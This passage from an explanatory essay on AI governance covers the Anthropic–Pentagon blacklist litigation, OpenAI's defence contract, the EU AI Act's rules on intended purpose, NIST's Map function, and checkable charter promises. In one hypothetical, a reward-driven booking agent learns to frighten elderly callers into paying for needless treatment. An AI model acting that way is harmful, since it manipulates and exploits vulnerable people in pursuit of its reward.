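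Anthropic's supporters reply that the danger was a pretext. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the California judge, Rita Lin, noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which doesn't fit a real fear of sabotage. Seventeen former national security officials point out that the defence secretary announced the designation four days before he made the formal determination. They also warn that AI companies will stop setting limits if doing so can get them blacklisted, MeriTalk reports.

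Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. The law firm asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for unpaid bills would now count as a risk too.

Both sides are describing Anthropic's ability to refuse, which protects people who might come under surveillance but could also leave an officer without an answer needed quickly. The government's worry about reliability is reasonable, but choosing another supplier could have addressed much of it. Barring contractors from using Anthropic in their defence work needs a stronger justification, though the appeals court accepted that no milder measure was available.

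On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings before (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

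OpenAI signed its own contract with the department. Barak (2026), an OpenAI researcher giving his personal view in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, says the contract rules out mass surveillance of Americans and directing autonomous weapons, and lets OpenAI build in its own safeguards. Commenters doubted that OpenAI could enforce these limits, because surveillance might look like ordinary data analysis, OpenAI might keep no record of the requests, and a contractor usually can't end a contract over a breach by the government. Barak agrees that the contract's wording won't settle the matter and that the test will be whether the safeguards and monitoring work.

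### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives a system's stated purpose legal consequences. It defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, advertisements and technical documents. Many systems count as high-risk because their intended purpose is on a list in the Act.

The same transcription model can therefore fall under different rules depending on its use. Captioning calls for deaf people isn't on the list, but sales coaching is if the system monitors and evaluates employees' performance. The Act bans coaching products that infer employees' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Police use of transcription alone isn't listed, but a police tool that judges the reliability of evidence is.

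The Act counts sales material when determining a system's purpose, which makes it harder for a provider to avoid its rules by describing that purpose narrowly. For example, a company can't rely on a manual that calls its product a captioning tool if its advertisements promote it for monitoring staff. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider misuse that they could reasonably foresee.

The EU AI Act also covers changes to a system's purpose. If a call centre turns a captioning product into a system for scoring staff, the call centre takes on the legal duties of a high-risk provider. The original maker must normally help by providing information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

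Some of the bans don't depend on intent. One forbids exploiting people's age, disability or poverty with "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Suppose the call company rewards its booking agent for completed appointments, and the agent learns to frighten elderly callers into paying for treatment they don't need. The founders could truthfully say that they wanted only to fill empty slots. Because the ban also covers effects, a regulator can rely on what happened to the callers without having to prove the founders' or the model's objective.

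Classifying by purpose works poorly for general-purpose models. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, mostly covered systems with particular uses. A large language model can summarise calls, write programs and sort job applications, so its maker could say that it had no particular purpose and avoid the list of high-risk uses. A small company that built a recruitment tool on the model would then carry all the duties, without knowing how the maker had trained or tested the model.

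Legislators therefore added rules for the models themselves. Developers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Khlaaf and colleagues criticise such thresholds because developers can produce equally capable models with less computing.

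The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed most duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. New bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material start on 2 December 2026.

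The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so changing a system's use to one of these, the most dangerous kind of change, may remove the law's protection.

### What NIST asks a project to record

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which is voluntary, divides the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Map comes closest to asking why a project exists. It asks an organisation to record:

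- the system's intended purposes, its users and the settings where they will use it
- the organisation's mission and its goals for AI
- the business value it expects
- how much risk it will tolerate
- the likely benefits and costs, including costs to people outside the organisation
- the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will oversee it
- risks from outside software and data

The organisation should then know enough to decide whether to start the project. NIST also expects it to repeat the exercise as the system and its context change.

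If the call product's founders answer honestly, the separate entries for purpose and business value could reveal their hope of selling an archive. Map is less helpful about attackers, because it covers impacts but doesn't specifically cover who would want to break in or what they would be after.

### A procedure for writing the charter

Combining NIST's questions with the evidence about assets, motives and drift gives a short procedure. The examples are for the call product.

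1. State the purpose and who benefits. The product saves clinic staff time, and the company earns a fee for each call. If it also hopes to sell data, the charter says so.
2. List the data and access that the purpose requires. Note-taking needs the current call and the patient's file, but no archive.
3. Name the adversaries that these assets attract. They include fraudsters who want account details, abusive relatives and clerks in debt.
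4. Set conditions for stopping. The company suspends the product if checks show that it leaves out allergies more often than an agreed limit.
5. Name who may change the purpose. The founders can't start keeping recordings unless the clinics and a representative of their patients agree.
6. Repeat the threat model when the purpose changes, or when the product gains a new kind of customer, data or user.

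The fourth step is easy to write badly, because people can stop a project only for a fault they can detect. Suppose the model omits an allergy from one summary in 1,000, and nurses check 200 random summaries a month. The chance that they find no omission that month is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so the product will usually pass. If they check 3,000, the chance falls to about 5%. The charter should therefore specify the limit, the number of summaries to check, and who pays for the checks.

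The fifth step deals with the problem that OpenAI and Anthropic illustrate. If a company can rewrite its promise whenever keeping it becomes expensive, the promise gives outsiders little protection. But a purpose that nobody can change is also dangerous, since founders can't foresee everything. Requiring the people who bear the risk to agree to any change lets the company revise its purpose as it learns, while making it harder to act only in its own interest.

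The procedure is untested. A small team could write all six entries on one page in part of a day and spend the rest of it examining the system.

### Promises that outsiders can check

A founder can easily write any purpose into a charter. Economists call a message cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to send, doesn't commit the sender to anything and can't be verified. If the purpose in a charter is cheap talk, it gives an analyst almost no information, because careful and careless companies will write the same things.

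The objection holds for vague clauses. Suppose half of the companies selling call products are careful and half are careless. If 95% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones say they take privacy seriously, a clinic that reads this claim from one company should raise its estimate that the company is careful from 50% to only 51%.

Now suppose 60% of the careful companies, but only 10% of the careless ones, would let an outside auditor check every month that they have deleted their recordings. Careful companies then make up 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%, of those that accept this clause. The second clause is informative because accepting it would be expensive for a careless company.

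The promises of AI companies and their customers vary in the same way:

| Promise | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's main duty is to humanity | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI will help a careful rival that is close to AGI | Whether it helps a rival, but not whether the conditions were met |
| OpenAI's non-profit will appoint the company's board | The appointments and the legal documents |
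| The Pentagon won't use OpenAI's models for mass surveillance of Americans | Very little, because much of the work is secret |
| A caption service will delete the text when a call ends | The servers, if the contract lets an auditor in |

Companies can make a promise checkable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could confirm whether a pause had happened. How much this helps depends on what they are allowed to see, whether they can publish it and who can dismiss them.

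A clause can also be easy to check but unimportant. A company could promise to publish a safety report every March and keep that promise with reports full of trivia. A vague promise can still have some effect. Employees can quote it when they argue with their managers, and Musk's lawsuit relied on statements about OpenAI's purpose, although the suit came too late.

For the call product, the promise about recordings is the most useful one to check, because so many of the possible harms depend on whether recordings exist. If the company says it deletes them but won't let anyone verify this, a clinic should plan as if the company still has them.
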